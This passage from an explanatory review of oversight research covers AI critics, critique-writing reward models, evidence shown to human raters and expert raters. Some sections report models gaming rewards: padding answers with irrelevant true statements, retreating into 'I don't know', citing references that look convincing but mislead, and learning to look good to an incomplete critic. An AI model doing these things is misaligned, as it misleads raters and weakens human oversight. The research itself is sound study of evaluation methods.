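The length bonus sets the balance between finding every problem and avoiding false alarms. Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward of 3.0 and one with five comments has a reward of 2.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique scores higher, by 3.2 to 2.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, by 3.9 to 3.6. A developer can change the balance without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for feedback training, because they considered it too expensive to collect ratings and train a model for each setting. The standard version of CriticGPT made four comments on average.

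### What CriticGPT caught and what it invented

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that rated answers for ChatGPT. These contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code and consult reference manuals. Other contractors then judged the critiques without knowing who or what had written them.

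The judges preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63 per cent of the time on naturally occurring errors and more than 80 per cent of the time on planted bugs. The lower figure is the better guide to ordinary use, because the critic had trained mostly on planted bugs. Even so, a rater had already caught each of the naturally occurring errors once, so they were easier than average for people to find. Neither test set included the natural errors that raters had missed, which are the ones a developer would most like a critic to catch.

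McAleese and colleagues found that the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments. Much of the critic's advantage therefore came from thoroughness. The next most important reason was gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, followed by the difficulty of some bugs.

Another test looked for errors that raters had missed. The researchers ran a version of CriticGPT without the search on answers from ChatGPT's training data that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which were not code. When the critic reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24 per cent of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6 per cent received a similarly low rating.

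The comparison may exaggerate how much the critiques helped the contractors. The critic had selected which answers to review, and those were probably worse than average. Contractors may also have been inclined to agree with any criticism they were shown. A developer could still use the critic only to select answers, sending the ones it flags for a second rating.

The researchers also tried teams in which contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, often deleting comments and less often adding their own. The teams covered serious problems much more fully than contractors working alone, and about as fully as CriticGPT alone. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than those of unassisted contractors. So the contractors helped mainly by filtering out bad comments. On naturally occurring errors, judges preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted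 contractors 60 per cent of the time, no better than CriticGPT's 63 per cent.

McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that CriticGPT still invented bugs at quite a high rate. It also exaggerated, complaining in the "/safedir" example that the program opened the file only for reading, although the user hadn't asked for anything else. A rater who believes an invented bug may mark down a correct program. This is a form of over-reliance, which researchers have measured in fact-checking. If a critic repeatedly invents the same kind of bug in similar code, the reward model could learn to penalise such code even when it is good. Random mistakes by raters would do less harm, because they partly cancel out.

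The evidence also doesn't cover errors spread over a long answer. The test programs were usually short, and the researchers did not investigate bugs distributed across many lines. Such errors may be harder to report because each comment in a critique refers to a quoted passage. For example, an answer about flu could consist entirely of true sentences about antibiotics and still mislead by never mentioning that flu is viral. A critic that looks for a passage to quote might find nothing to criticise.

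### From finding faults to choosing the better answer

AI critiques can help people find more faults without helping them choose the better of two answers, and training on human feedback depends on that choice. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult competitive programming problems, where automatic tests show which programs are correct. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed the tests and one that failed, with a critique of each. They had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and could not run the code. The critiques made no significant difference to how often the contractors chose correctly.

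The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task. The chat model rarely solved such problems, so the researchers had to sample many programs to get a correct one. The critic, an early version without the search, had only one attempt at each critique and couldn't spot the bugs in the programs that failed.

Saunders and colleagues had similar trouble with summaries. They first asked labelers to choose between two summaries, and counted a choice as accurate if it matched the combined judgment of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people made a single labeler significantly more accurate, but any gain from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. Measuring the effect took so much labeling that the researchers switched from comparisons to counting faults.

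Critiques written by a model did not measurably improve the rater's choice in either of the experiments that measured it. Human-written criticisms did help, which suggests that the format was not the obstacle and that better critiques would help. These critics date from 2022 and 2024, and current models are far better than the ones they used, so a new trial could well succeed.

### Critics rewarded for results

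Researchers often train newer critics without anyone ranking their critiques. They let a chat model revise its answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the revision is good. This avoids the problem of contractors preferring stylish critiques, but Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that critics trained this way became too cautious or too aggressive, depending on the reward. They trained critics on mathematics problems with known answers. When they rewarded a critic only for correct revisions, its critiques seldom spoiled a correct answer but left many wrong ones unchanged. When they gave most of the reward for turning wrong answers into right ones, the critiques also led the chat model to change correct answers to wrong ones.

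In both cases, the critic had not learned to tell right answers from wrong ones. *Critique-RL* therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns a reward only for correctly judging whether the original answer is right. In the second, it earns a reward for a correct revision and a smaller one for judging the original correctly. The table shows the accuracy of the model Qwen2.5-7B on three sets of mathematics problems.

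| Percentage of correct answers | MATH | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers, no critic | 45.7 | 75.7 | 63.4 |
| Revised after a critic trained by imitation | 51.8 | 78.8 | 59.5 |
| Revised after a *Critique-RL* critic | 58.4 | 87.7 | 65.8 |

On AQuA, the critic trained by imitation made the answers worse. The two-stage critic improved answers on all three sets, and on MATH it judged the original answer correctly 85 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the imitation critic. The researchers had trained the model that read these critiques to revise its answers in line with them. A human rater may ignore a good critique or believe a bad one, so the gains may not carry over to people.

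Critics can also fail by approving almost everything. In *Stepwise Think-Critique*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to solve mathematics problems and judge each step as it worked. The model first learned to imitate about 5,000 solutions with critiques written by GPT-5. After this training, it accepted 98.8 per cent of correct final answers but rejected only 11.4 per cent of wrong ones.

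The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for judging the final answer correctly. It rejected 42.6 per cent of wrong answers after this training, while its acceptance of correct ones fell to 89.8 per cent. Training with rewards only for solving the problem and using the right format raised the rejection rate to just 21.2 per cent. Most of the improvement therefore came from rewarding correct judgements, but the model still approved more than half of the wrong answers.

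We can use the rates above to estimate what share of the answers the model approved were wrong. After the imitation stage, it was about 25 per cent, compared with about 27 per cent of all answers, so approval was almost no evidence that an answer was right. After reinforcement learning, it was about 21 per cent, compared with 29 per cent of all answers. A rater who stopped checking whenever the model approved an answer would still accept many errors.

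The error formula shows how such a critic would affect ratings. In the earlier example, half of the raters knew the truth about antibiotics and 49.5 per cent chose the false answer. Suppose a critic sometimes catches the false claim and never invents a fault in the true answer, and uninformed raters believe the critic whenever it catches the claim. The following table shows the result with b and s still at 0.1 and 0.89.

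| Share of false answers the critic catches | Share of raters who know the truth (k) | Raters who choose the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (no critic) | 0.50 | 49.5% |
| 11.4% | 0.56 | 45% |
| 42.6% | 0.71 | 33% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

Even a perfect critic, like the note in the earlier test, does not correct the errors of raters like Ben. The two catch rates in the middle come from one model with 1.5 billion parameters judging its own mathematics, so they are weak evidence of how a large current model would do on medical questions. They still show that a developer should measure a critic's performance on wrong answers separately. If 90 per cent of answers are correct, a critic that approves everything is right 90 per cent of the time but catches none of the wrong answers.

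Outside mathematics and code, there is often no known answer to check a revision against. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge instead. For each critique, a chat model wrote five revisions, and the judge compared each with the original answer twice, with their order swapped the second time. The critic's reward was the share of comparisons that the revisions won, with ties counting as half.

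Yu and colleagues compared this method with training a critic on the AI judge's preferences between the critiques themselves. With Llama 2 7B as the critic, revisions scored 81 per cent against the original answers under the first method, 72 per cent under the second and 71 per cent with no extra training. The tests covered conversation, summaries, question answering, mathematics and code. The results fit McAleese and colleagues' view that it is hard to recognise a good critique by reading it.

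But a critic trained this way depends on the judge's preferences. If the judge favours warmth over accuracy, as Ben does, the critic can earn its reward by advising the chat model to sound more supportive. Such a critique might contain no false statements and still strengthen a rater's preference for the agreeing answer.

### Reward models that write critiques

Some developers have built the critique into the reward model. A generative reward model writes a comparison of two answers and then names the better one, whereas the reward models described earlier only produce a number. Developers usually train it by rewarding it when it names the answer that human raters preferred. Because there are only two answers to choose from, it can often name the preferred one even when the reasoning in its comparison is wrong.

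Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared models' reasons for preferring an answer with the reasons people wrote in the HelpSteer3 dataset. When a model chose the same answer as the people, its reasons were still flawed 26 per cent of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 per cent for a smaller model built specifically for judging answers. In mathematics, by contrast, models very rarely reached a correct answer by faulty reasoning.

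The figures are approximate, because another AI model scored how similar the reasons were, and a model could lose marks for finding a real fault that the person hadn't mentioned. On 49 hand-labelled critiques, the scoring agreed with the labels in 80 to 94 per cent of cases, depending on the exact method.

Wang and colleagues then trained their own reward models to give better reasons for their choices. A model received nothing for choosing the wrong answer, one point for choosing the right one, and a bonus if its main criticisms also matched the human ones closely enough. Most datasets record only which answer people chose, so the researchers trained another model to predict the bonus where nobody had written an explanation. Adding the bonus raised the reward model's accuracy on all seven benchmarks, for example from 71.3 to 73.8 per cent on HelpSteer3.

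Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, take more detail from the human explanations. They used 60,000 comparisons, of which 12,000 came with a written explanation. From these explanations, a helper model learned to list the key points that a good critique of a particular pair of answers should cover. It then checked whether the reward model's critique covered each point correctly, missed it or got it wrong. The score is

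2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points covered correctly, u the number missed and e the number that the critique got wrong. A critique that covers three points, misses one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had missed both of the other points instead, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a false statement costs more than an omission. When all of the reward model's attempts at a comparison chose the wrong answer, the researchers showed it which points it had missed or misstated and let it try again, without revealing which answer was right.

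### Whether better critiques produce a better chat model

Both of the 2026 papers then trained chat models with their reward models. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same chat model. The first learned from their reward model, which was trained with the help of human explanations, and the second from a reward model rewarded only for correct choices. Four AI judges compared the two copies' answers. On average, the first copy won 52 per cent of the comparisons, lost 39 per cent and tied the rest. It also gave shorter answers, so the judges were not simply rewarding length.

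Li and colleagues ran a similar test with different models and included their own version of Wang and colleagues' method. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions that a program can check, and AI judges score the other two benchmarks.

| Chat model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 84.8 | 39.6 | 15.2 |
| Reward model trained on choices only | 83.7 | 40.5 | 19.2 |
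| Wang and colleagues' method | 84.1 | 40.4 | 19.7 |
| *EnGRICH* | 87.1 | 42.8 | 21.4 |

*EnGRICH* did best on all three, and the IFEval result can't reflect an AI judge's taste. But Wang and colleagues' method barely differed from training on choices alone, although it had clearly done better in their own test. The benefit of human explanations evidently depends on the models and on how the developer uses the explanations.

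These experiments come close to showing that critiques lead to a better chat model, but they reverse the roles that people and models had in CriticGPT. People wrote explanations that taught a reward model to judge, and no human rater read an AI-written critique before giving a rating. The results make it more plausible that better-informed judgements improve the chat model, but they do not show that an AI critic improves human judgements enough to do so.

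Saunders and colleagues left training on assisted ratings to future work. McAleese and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would compare chat models trained on ratings made with and without critiques, but that it was too expensive. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data and a better model. None of the newer papers discussed here made that comparison, so the evidence is still mainly that critics help human raters detect errors.

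A critic that does well in tests may do less well in training, because researchers test it on answers that a chat model already gives, and training changes those answers. If raters rely on a critic that catches invented statistics but misses misleading omissions, the chat model will learn to invent fewer statistics and may learn to mislead by omission more often. Saunders and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model trained against an incomplete critic could learn to produce answers that only look good to people.

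A developer could test this by giving the same pairs of answers to two groups of raters, only one of which sees the critiques, and then training two copies of a chat model, one on each group's ratings. Experts who had not seen the critiques would then look for errors in both models' new answers. The developer would have to repeat the check as training went on, since the chat model might take a while to learn to make the errors that the critic misses.

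## Search results and evidence shown to raters

A critique gives Ana another opinion of an answer, but she still has to decide whether to believe the critique. A passage about flu from a health agency's website might help her more. AI systems can find such passages in seconds, and several research groups have studied whether the passages help people judge answers.

### Answers that cite their sources

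In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to search the web, copy passages from the pages they opened and write answers citing those passages. Raters then compared pairs of answers with their references. The researchers argued that it is much easier to judge whether a passage supports a claim than whether the claim is true. It is also easier to write clear instructions for judging support, so raters agree more often. In 56 per cent of comparisons, raters preferred the best model's answer to one written by a person using the same browser.

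Nakano and colleagues also noted that the method rewards a model for picking references that raters find convincing, even if those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. The model already tended to accept whatever a question assumed. When someone asked whether making a wish leads to success, it replied that people can make wishes come true by the power of thought. Citations also make answers look more authoritative, which may lead people to trust those answers too much.

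DeepMind's GopherCite backed each answer with a word-for-word quotation from a web page. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, asked raters whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. The best versions met both standards on 80 per cent of short factual questions and 67 per cent of requests for an explanation. These figures rose to about 90 and 80 per cent when the system declined to answer the roughly 30 per cent of questions with the lowest reward model scores.

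But GopherCite did no better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common false answers. A quotation can support a false answer if the page it comes from is wrong or describes a fictional world. A true quotation can also mislead. For example, doctors sometimes prescribe antibiotics to people with flu because a bacterial infection can follow it. A rater who saw only a sentence about those prescriptions might take it as support for the agreeing answer.

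### A fact-checker that knows when it is unsure

The most detailed test of evidence for raters comes from Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, then called Bard, had given to users. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the researchers treated the majority verdict as correct. They then trained Gemini 1.5 Pro to check a sentence in five steps:

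1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the search results.
4. It explains what the quotations imply about each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which is accurate only if every claim is.

The researchers ran this AI checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs and took the most common verdict. The checker's confidence was the share of the remaining runs that gave this verdict. If 33 runs remained and 20 of them called a sentence accurate, the confidence would be 0.61.

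The checker's verdict was correct for 87.7 per cent of sentences. Crowdworkers, who could research the sentences online, were right 75.1 per cent of the time individually and 80.6 per cent by majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was 0.62 or less, the checker was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the crowdworkers' majority vote was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

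Jain and colleagues therefore let the checker decide the other 1,638 sentences and gave these 280 to people. From the figures above, the checker was right on about 1,682 of all 1,918 sentences and about 169 of the 280 uncertain ones, so it was right on about 1,513 of the 1,638 it kept, or 92 per cent. The following table adds the correct verdicts on the 280 sentences, depending on who judges them.

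| Who judges the 280 uncertain sentences | Accuracy on the 280 | Correct out of 1,918 | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI checker | 60.5% | 1,682 | 87.7% |
| Crowdworkers without assistance | 71.3% | 1,713 | 89.3% |
| Crowdworkers with evidence | 84.5% | 1,750 | 91.2% |
| Perfect raters (imaginary) | 100% | 1,793 | 93.5% |

The published figure for crowdworkers with evidence is 91.3 per cent, and the small difference comes from rounding. The last row shows the limit of this kind of routing, because no person looks at the roughly 125 sentences that the checker got wrong with higher confidence. To find such mistakes, a developer also has to send people a random sample of the confident verdicts.

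The researchers chose the cut-off of 0.62 using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, which probably raises the measured accuracy a little. A range of other cut-offs also gave higher accuracy than the checker alone.

### Quotations helped, verdicts misled

The researchers next asked which parts of the checker's output to show people who judge the uncertain sentences. They divided crowdworkers into ten groups of about 72. One group worked without help, and the others saw different parts of the output. The table gives the accuracy of individual ratings for three of the groups.

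| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Checker right | Checker wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

One of the paper's charts gives the unassisted group's accuracy as 69.3 per cent, but its appendix gives 67.3, which fits the other two figures in the row better. The quotations therefore raised accuracy by four to six points, depending on which figure is correct. They helped when the checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong, perhaps because a rater can read the same quotation and reach a different conclusion from the checker's.

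The reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the checker was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. The 45 per cent figure is an estimate calculated from the other two in its row. It means that raters who saw a wrong verdict did worse than a coin toss, although unassisted raters got most of the same sentences right. This is over-reliance, which means following an AI assistant's verdict when the rater would have done better alone. It happened even though the researchers had warned raters that the output could be misleading and labelled each verdict as possibly incorrect.

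Whether to show the verdict depends on how often it is right. Let a be the share of sentences that the checker gets right, and suppose that the rates in the table hold for any value of a. Raters' accuracy is then:

with quotations only: 79.3a + 64(1 − a)

with reasoning and verdicts as well: 86a + 45(1 − a)

Raters do equally well with the verdict or with only the quotations when a is about 0.74, and below that they do better with only the quotations. Above about 0.76, the checker alone is more accurate than raters with either kind of help. Showing raters the verdict is therefore the best choice only in the narrow range between those values. The true rates would vary with the difficulty of the sentences and the skill of the raters, but the calculation shows why even an accurate verdict can be a poor thing to show raters.

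Two other forms of assistance did not make raters more accurate than the unassisted group. Raters who saw search results without selected quotations were right 68.7 per cent of the time and took the longest over each sentence. Another group saw two full outputs side by side, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was not. These raters didn't over-rely on the checker, but they were right 64.9 per cent of the time. Jain and colleagues point out that they had not trained the checker to argue both sides and that the format gave raters a great deal to read.

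The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their ratings were correct. The bonus didn't significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still over-relied on them.

### The benefit faded with practice

The 84.5 per cent in the routing table came from a later experiment that was open to people who had taken part before, so some of the raters had already practised the task. It is also the accuracy of their majority vote. Individually, those raters were right 75.1 per cent of the time on the uncertain sentences.

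In a later round with more practised raters, individuals without assistance reached 74.1 per cent on the same sentences, almost as high. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. With routing and majority votes, overall accuracy was 90.3 per cent without assistance and 90.5 per cent with quotations. Much of the earlier rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent may therefore have come from practice rather than evidence.

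The fullest output, which included the checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence, now lowered individual accuracy on the uncertain sentences from 74.1 to 70.0 per cent. As raters improve, they gain less from the checker when it is right and lose more when it is wrong. A developer therefore can't test a form of assistance once on new raters and assume it will keep working.

### Twenty minutes of research

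Raters might resist a wrong verdict if they had longer to investigate it. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an artificial language. Each had two possible answers, and participants could not find the right one just by pasting the question into a search engine.

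Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read an answer and argument from GPT-4, revised their estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools, and gave a final estimate. The researchers told participants that the AI was correct most of the time but not always, and it was right on 36 of the 48 questions (75 per cent).

About half of the participants also received research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its own answer. In an example from the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), two translations of a sentence about crying at a funeral differed by one word, and the guidance suggested looking up both words.

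Participants with guidance were right 73 per cent of the time and those without it 74 per cent, which is not a significant difference. Someone who accepted every AI answer and did no research would have scored 75 per cent. In the first of two waves of participants, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse. The gap disappeared in the second wave, when each correct answer earned up to $15 extra. But that wave was smaller and had different instructions, so the money may not have been the reason.

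Participants became more confident in the AI's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. When they found nothing against the AI's answer, many participants took this as a sign that it was right. One who had struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

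It is reasonable to become somewhat more confident in an answer after searching for evidence against it and finding none. Suppose an answer has a 75 per cent chance of being right, and 20 minutes of research would expose one wrong answer in five. Someone who finds no error should raise their confidence to about 79 per cent. Their confidence in the wrong answers they expose should drop to zero, so their average confidence across all wrong answers should fall from 75 to about 63 per cent. The participants' average confidence in wrong answers rose instead, which suggests that they gave too much weight to finding nothing or misread what they found.

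GPT-4's guidance was only moderately good. A specialist reviewed its suggestions for the 12 questions it got wrong and judged which would help a non-expert find the right answer. Each question had at least one helpful suggestion, but only 39 per cent of all the suggestions were helpful, and 55 per cent of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority. A participant who worked through the list would spend much of the 20 minutes on suggestions that couldn't reveal the error.

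Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who searched the web without seeing an AI answer. They too averaged 73 per cent, but their scores varied far more. The best two scored about 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the AI's answers. A group of ten is too small to prove much, but seeing the AI's answers may have moved people's scores towards the AI's own score of 75 per cent, which would raise the scores of weak researchers and lower those of strong ones.

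Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusions to the simple kinds of help they tested and to questions with two possible answers. They expect the bias might be weaker where answers are easier to check, for example because the judges are experts. They did not test longer debates between AI models, and they say we can learn little from their results about AI-assisted evaluation in general.

### When people simply defer to the AI

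*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study with more encouraging results, found that people working with an AI model could beat both the model and their own unaided performance. Participants answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. Some questions came from MMLU, a set of exam questions on specialised subjects. Others came from QuALITY, which asks about stories of around 5,000 words that participants had only five minutes to consult.

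| Percentage of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, with its best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |

These results come from four people per set of questions. Bowman and colleagues had left out a fifth person in each group who did better alone than the model, because they wanted to study people who needed its help. Unlike raters of new answers, participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the model.

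Participants reported that they cross-examined the model, for example by asking about each option separately. But Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that longer conversations on MMLU were associated with worse results. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues suggest that some of the gain came from people answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answer on the rest.

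A rough calculation supports this for MMLU. If people guess at random among the four options when they don't know the answer, they must know about 43 per cent of the answers to score 57.2 per cent alone. If they accept the model's answer on the remaining 57 per cent, and it is right 57.2 per cent of the time, they will score 43 + 33, or about 76 per cent, almost exactly what they achieved. On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72 per cent, below the 76.8 per cent they achieved, so they must have done more than accept the model's answer when they didn't know. Recchia and colleagues likewise found no link between the length of a conversation and success on QuALITY, where participants could use the model to find passages and then read them themselves.

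The calculation assumes that people always know when they know the answer, and that the model does as well on questions they find hard as on other questions. The transcripts are also inconclusive, because hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes. Still, the reanalysis is a reason not to treat the MMLU result as proof that people can spot a model's errors by questioning it.

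The strategy also stops working once a model knows nearly everything its users know. In an earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 192 people answered two-option questions with help from GPT-3.5. On their own they were right 55 per cent of the time, so by the same reasoning they knew about one answer in ten. If they had answered those themselves and accepted the model's answer on the rest, they would have scored at most 77.5 per cent, barely above the model's own 75. Participants who only chatted with the model scored 69 per cent, significantly worse than the model alone. Those who first read its arguments for both answers scored 73 per cent and did better than the others when the model was wrong.

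### What to show and what to withhold

AI assistance helped raters in the DeepMind experiments, at least new ones, but not in the experiments on confirmation bias. The most important difference is probably what people saw. In the DeepMind group that benefited, raters read quotations and never saw the checker's verdict. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, everyone read the AI's answer and its argument before starting their research, and the guidance gave them questions rather than evidence. When DeepMind's raters did see reasoning and verdicts, they too accepted the AI's mistakes.

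DeepMind compared assisted raters with unassisted ones, whereas Recchia and colleagues compared two groups that had both seen the AI's answer. Their finding that the guidance added nothing to that answer therefore doesn't show whether quotations would have helped.

The topics differed too. A search can often settle a claim about algae or vitamin C, but the meaning of a legal rule in an unusual case may remain unclear even after a rater finds the right page. Finally, DeepMind gave people only the sentences on which the checker was unsure and less accurate than they were, whereas Recchia and colleagues' participants judged every question, including the many on which the AI was right and they had little to add.

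An experiment could separate these explanations by giving people the legal and surgical questions with quotations, and showing the AI's answer to only half of the people. Until someone runs it, the evidence favours showing raters quotations with links to the sources, and withholding the AI's verdict, confidence and reasoning. Asking raters for their own view first probably won't be enough, since Recchia and colleagues did this and their participants still moved towards wrong answers.

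If an AI model picks only passages that support an answer, raters will tend to approve the answer even if they don't see the model's opinion. It would be safer to have the model search for evidence on both sides, as DeepMind's checker did, and to use a different model from the one that wrote the answer. As with critics, designers should measure the results separately on items where the AI is wrong.

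All of these studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Current models make fewer mistakes, so a smaller share of sentences would need a person's judgement. Those sentences might be much harder to check.

None of this shows whether evidence reduces preference bias. Jain and colleagues, Recchia and colleagues, and Bowman and colleagues asked people what was true, not which answer they preferred. WebGPT and GopherCite raters did state a preference, but both answers in the comparisons used for training came with quoted passages, so their choices don't show the passages' effect. Quotations about flu could help Ana, but they, like the note and the critic, probably wouldn't change Ben's rating.

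### Search results used directly as a reward

Developers can also leave raters out and let a program compare the model's answers with search results during training. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) describes a reward with three parts:

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·q

An AI system extracts T factual claims from an answer and finds that search results support F of them. The first part of the reward is roughly the share of claims that are supported. This part alone could favour very short answers, so the second part rewards detail. The third part uses q, which is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from a reference model and 0 otherwise. The developer sets λ and μ, the weights on the last two parts.

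Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a simpler reward. They collected up to ten web pages for each training prompt in advance. During training, a program picked the most relevant passages, and another model looked for contradictions between them and the answer. The answer earned a reward of 1 if that model found none and 0 if it found any.

The two rewards can rank answers differently. Suppose a short answer makes two claims, both supported by the sources, and a long answer makes ten, eight supported and two contradicted. With λ at 0.1 and the third part left out, the first formula gives the short answer 0.78 and the long one 0.95, while the all-or-nothing reward gives them 1 and 0.

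Chen and colleagues compared several rewards by training copies of the model Qwen3-8B. The graded reward in the table is VeriScore, the measure of supported claims that the formula above is based on. The last column measures general quality, and higher is better.

| Reward used in training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
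| AI judge's rating of overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Graded, by share of claims supported | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

Training on the AI judge's ratings made long answers less accurate. In one example the researchers examined, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, because the judge gave more weight to detail. The graded reward cut errors substantially but lowered general quality. Chen and colleagues found that models could exploit this reward by adding true but irrelevant statements or falling back on vague, safe ones.

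The all-or-nothing reward reduced errors most, mainly by teaching the model to leave out what it was unsure of. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. An answer of "I don't know" contradicts nothing and so earns the full reward. After training, the model gave that answer to 55 per cent of the questions in a set about obscure facts, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 22 to 40 per cent. A model can exploit this reward by saying almost nothing, which happened when the researchers weakened the term that keeps the model close to its starting point.

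Searching during training takes a lot of time and compute. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that VeriScore needed an average of about 33 searches and 336,000 input tokens to calculate a reward. The paper proposes checking answers against checklists prepared in advance, which needs no searches during training. *EAVer* (2026) keeps the searches but trains a single model to group related claims, decide when to search and reuse evidence already found. Chen and colleagues saved time by checking the whole answer at once instead of claim by claim.

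A reward of this kind would mark down the answer that agrees with the user about flu, because medical websites contradict it, regardless of what Ana believes or Ben likes. But it would give full marks to an answer that praises the user's foresight, makes no false claim and never mentions that antibiotics won't help. There would also be nothing to check when a user asks whether a sister deserved to be shouted at.

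## Expert raters

A developer could also replace Ana with a pharmacist, who would see the fault without needing a critique or quotation. An expert may spend longer on each answer and hold it to a different standard, for example by marking it down for omitting side effects.

Experts can rate a model's answers, write reference answers for it to imitate, or write rubrics, which are lists of grading criteria. A rating covers only the answers the expert saw, whereas a developer can reuse a rubric for every new answer to the same question. People who can recognise a good answer can't always write one. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), 16 professors of contract law answered students' questions, then compared their colleagues' answers with those of two AI models without knowing who had written which. They preferred the AI answer 75 per cent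 of the time. Training those models to imitate the professors' answers would probably have made them worse by the professors' own standards.

### Knowledge and care

The best-known evidence that knowledge matters comes from GPQA, a set of 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that skilled people from outside the field got 34 per cent right, although they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. People with a PhD in the field, or working towards one, got 65 per cent right. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so if people guess whenever they don't know, the outsiders knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the experts about 53 per cent.

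The writers meant the questions to be hard to answer with a web search, so the gap is larger than it would be for most of what people ask a chat assistant.

Experts may also do better because they take more care. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how specialists, attentive non-experts and crowdworkers labelled texts, which is simpler than rating answers. On texts that AI models labelled consistently, specialists agreed with one another 93 per cent of the time. The attentive non-experts did about as well, and the crowdworkers did much worse. On texts where the AI models disagreed, the specialists' agreement fell to 60 per cent. When the material is easy, a developer may therefore get most of the benefit of experts by hiring careful non-experts, or by keeping raters long enough to improve with practice, as DeepMind's fact-checkers did.

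### The same answers, rated by experts and others

Many comparisons of raters use kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether people notice when an answer takes the user's side, a skill that matters for sycophancy. They had GPT-5.6 reply, as either a friend or a therapist, to Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. Two annotators from a university counselling programme and 94 members of the public then marked what the replies did. In 30 instances, both trained annotators saw the reply endorsing the user's account of events or judgement of other people. The public's majority vote identified only 18 of these (60 per cent), even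 though the questionnaire asked about such endorsement directly.

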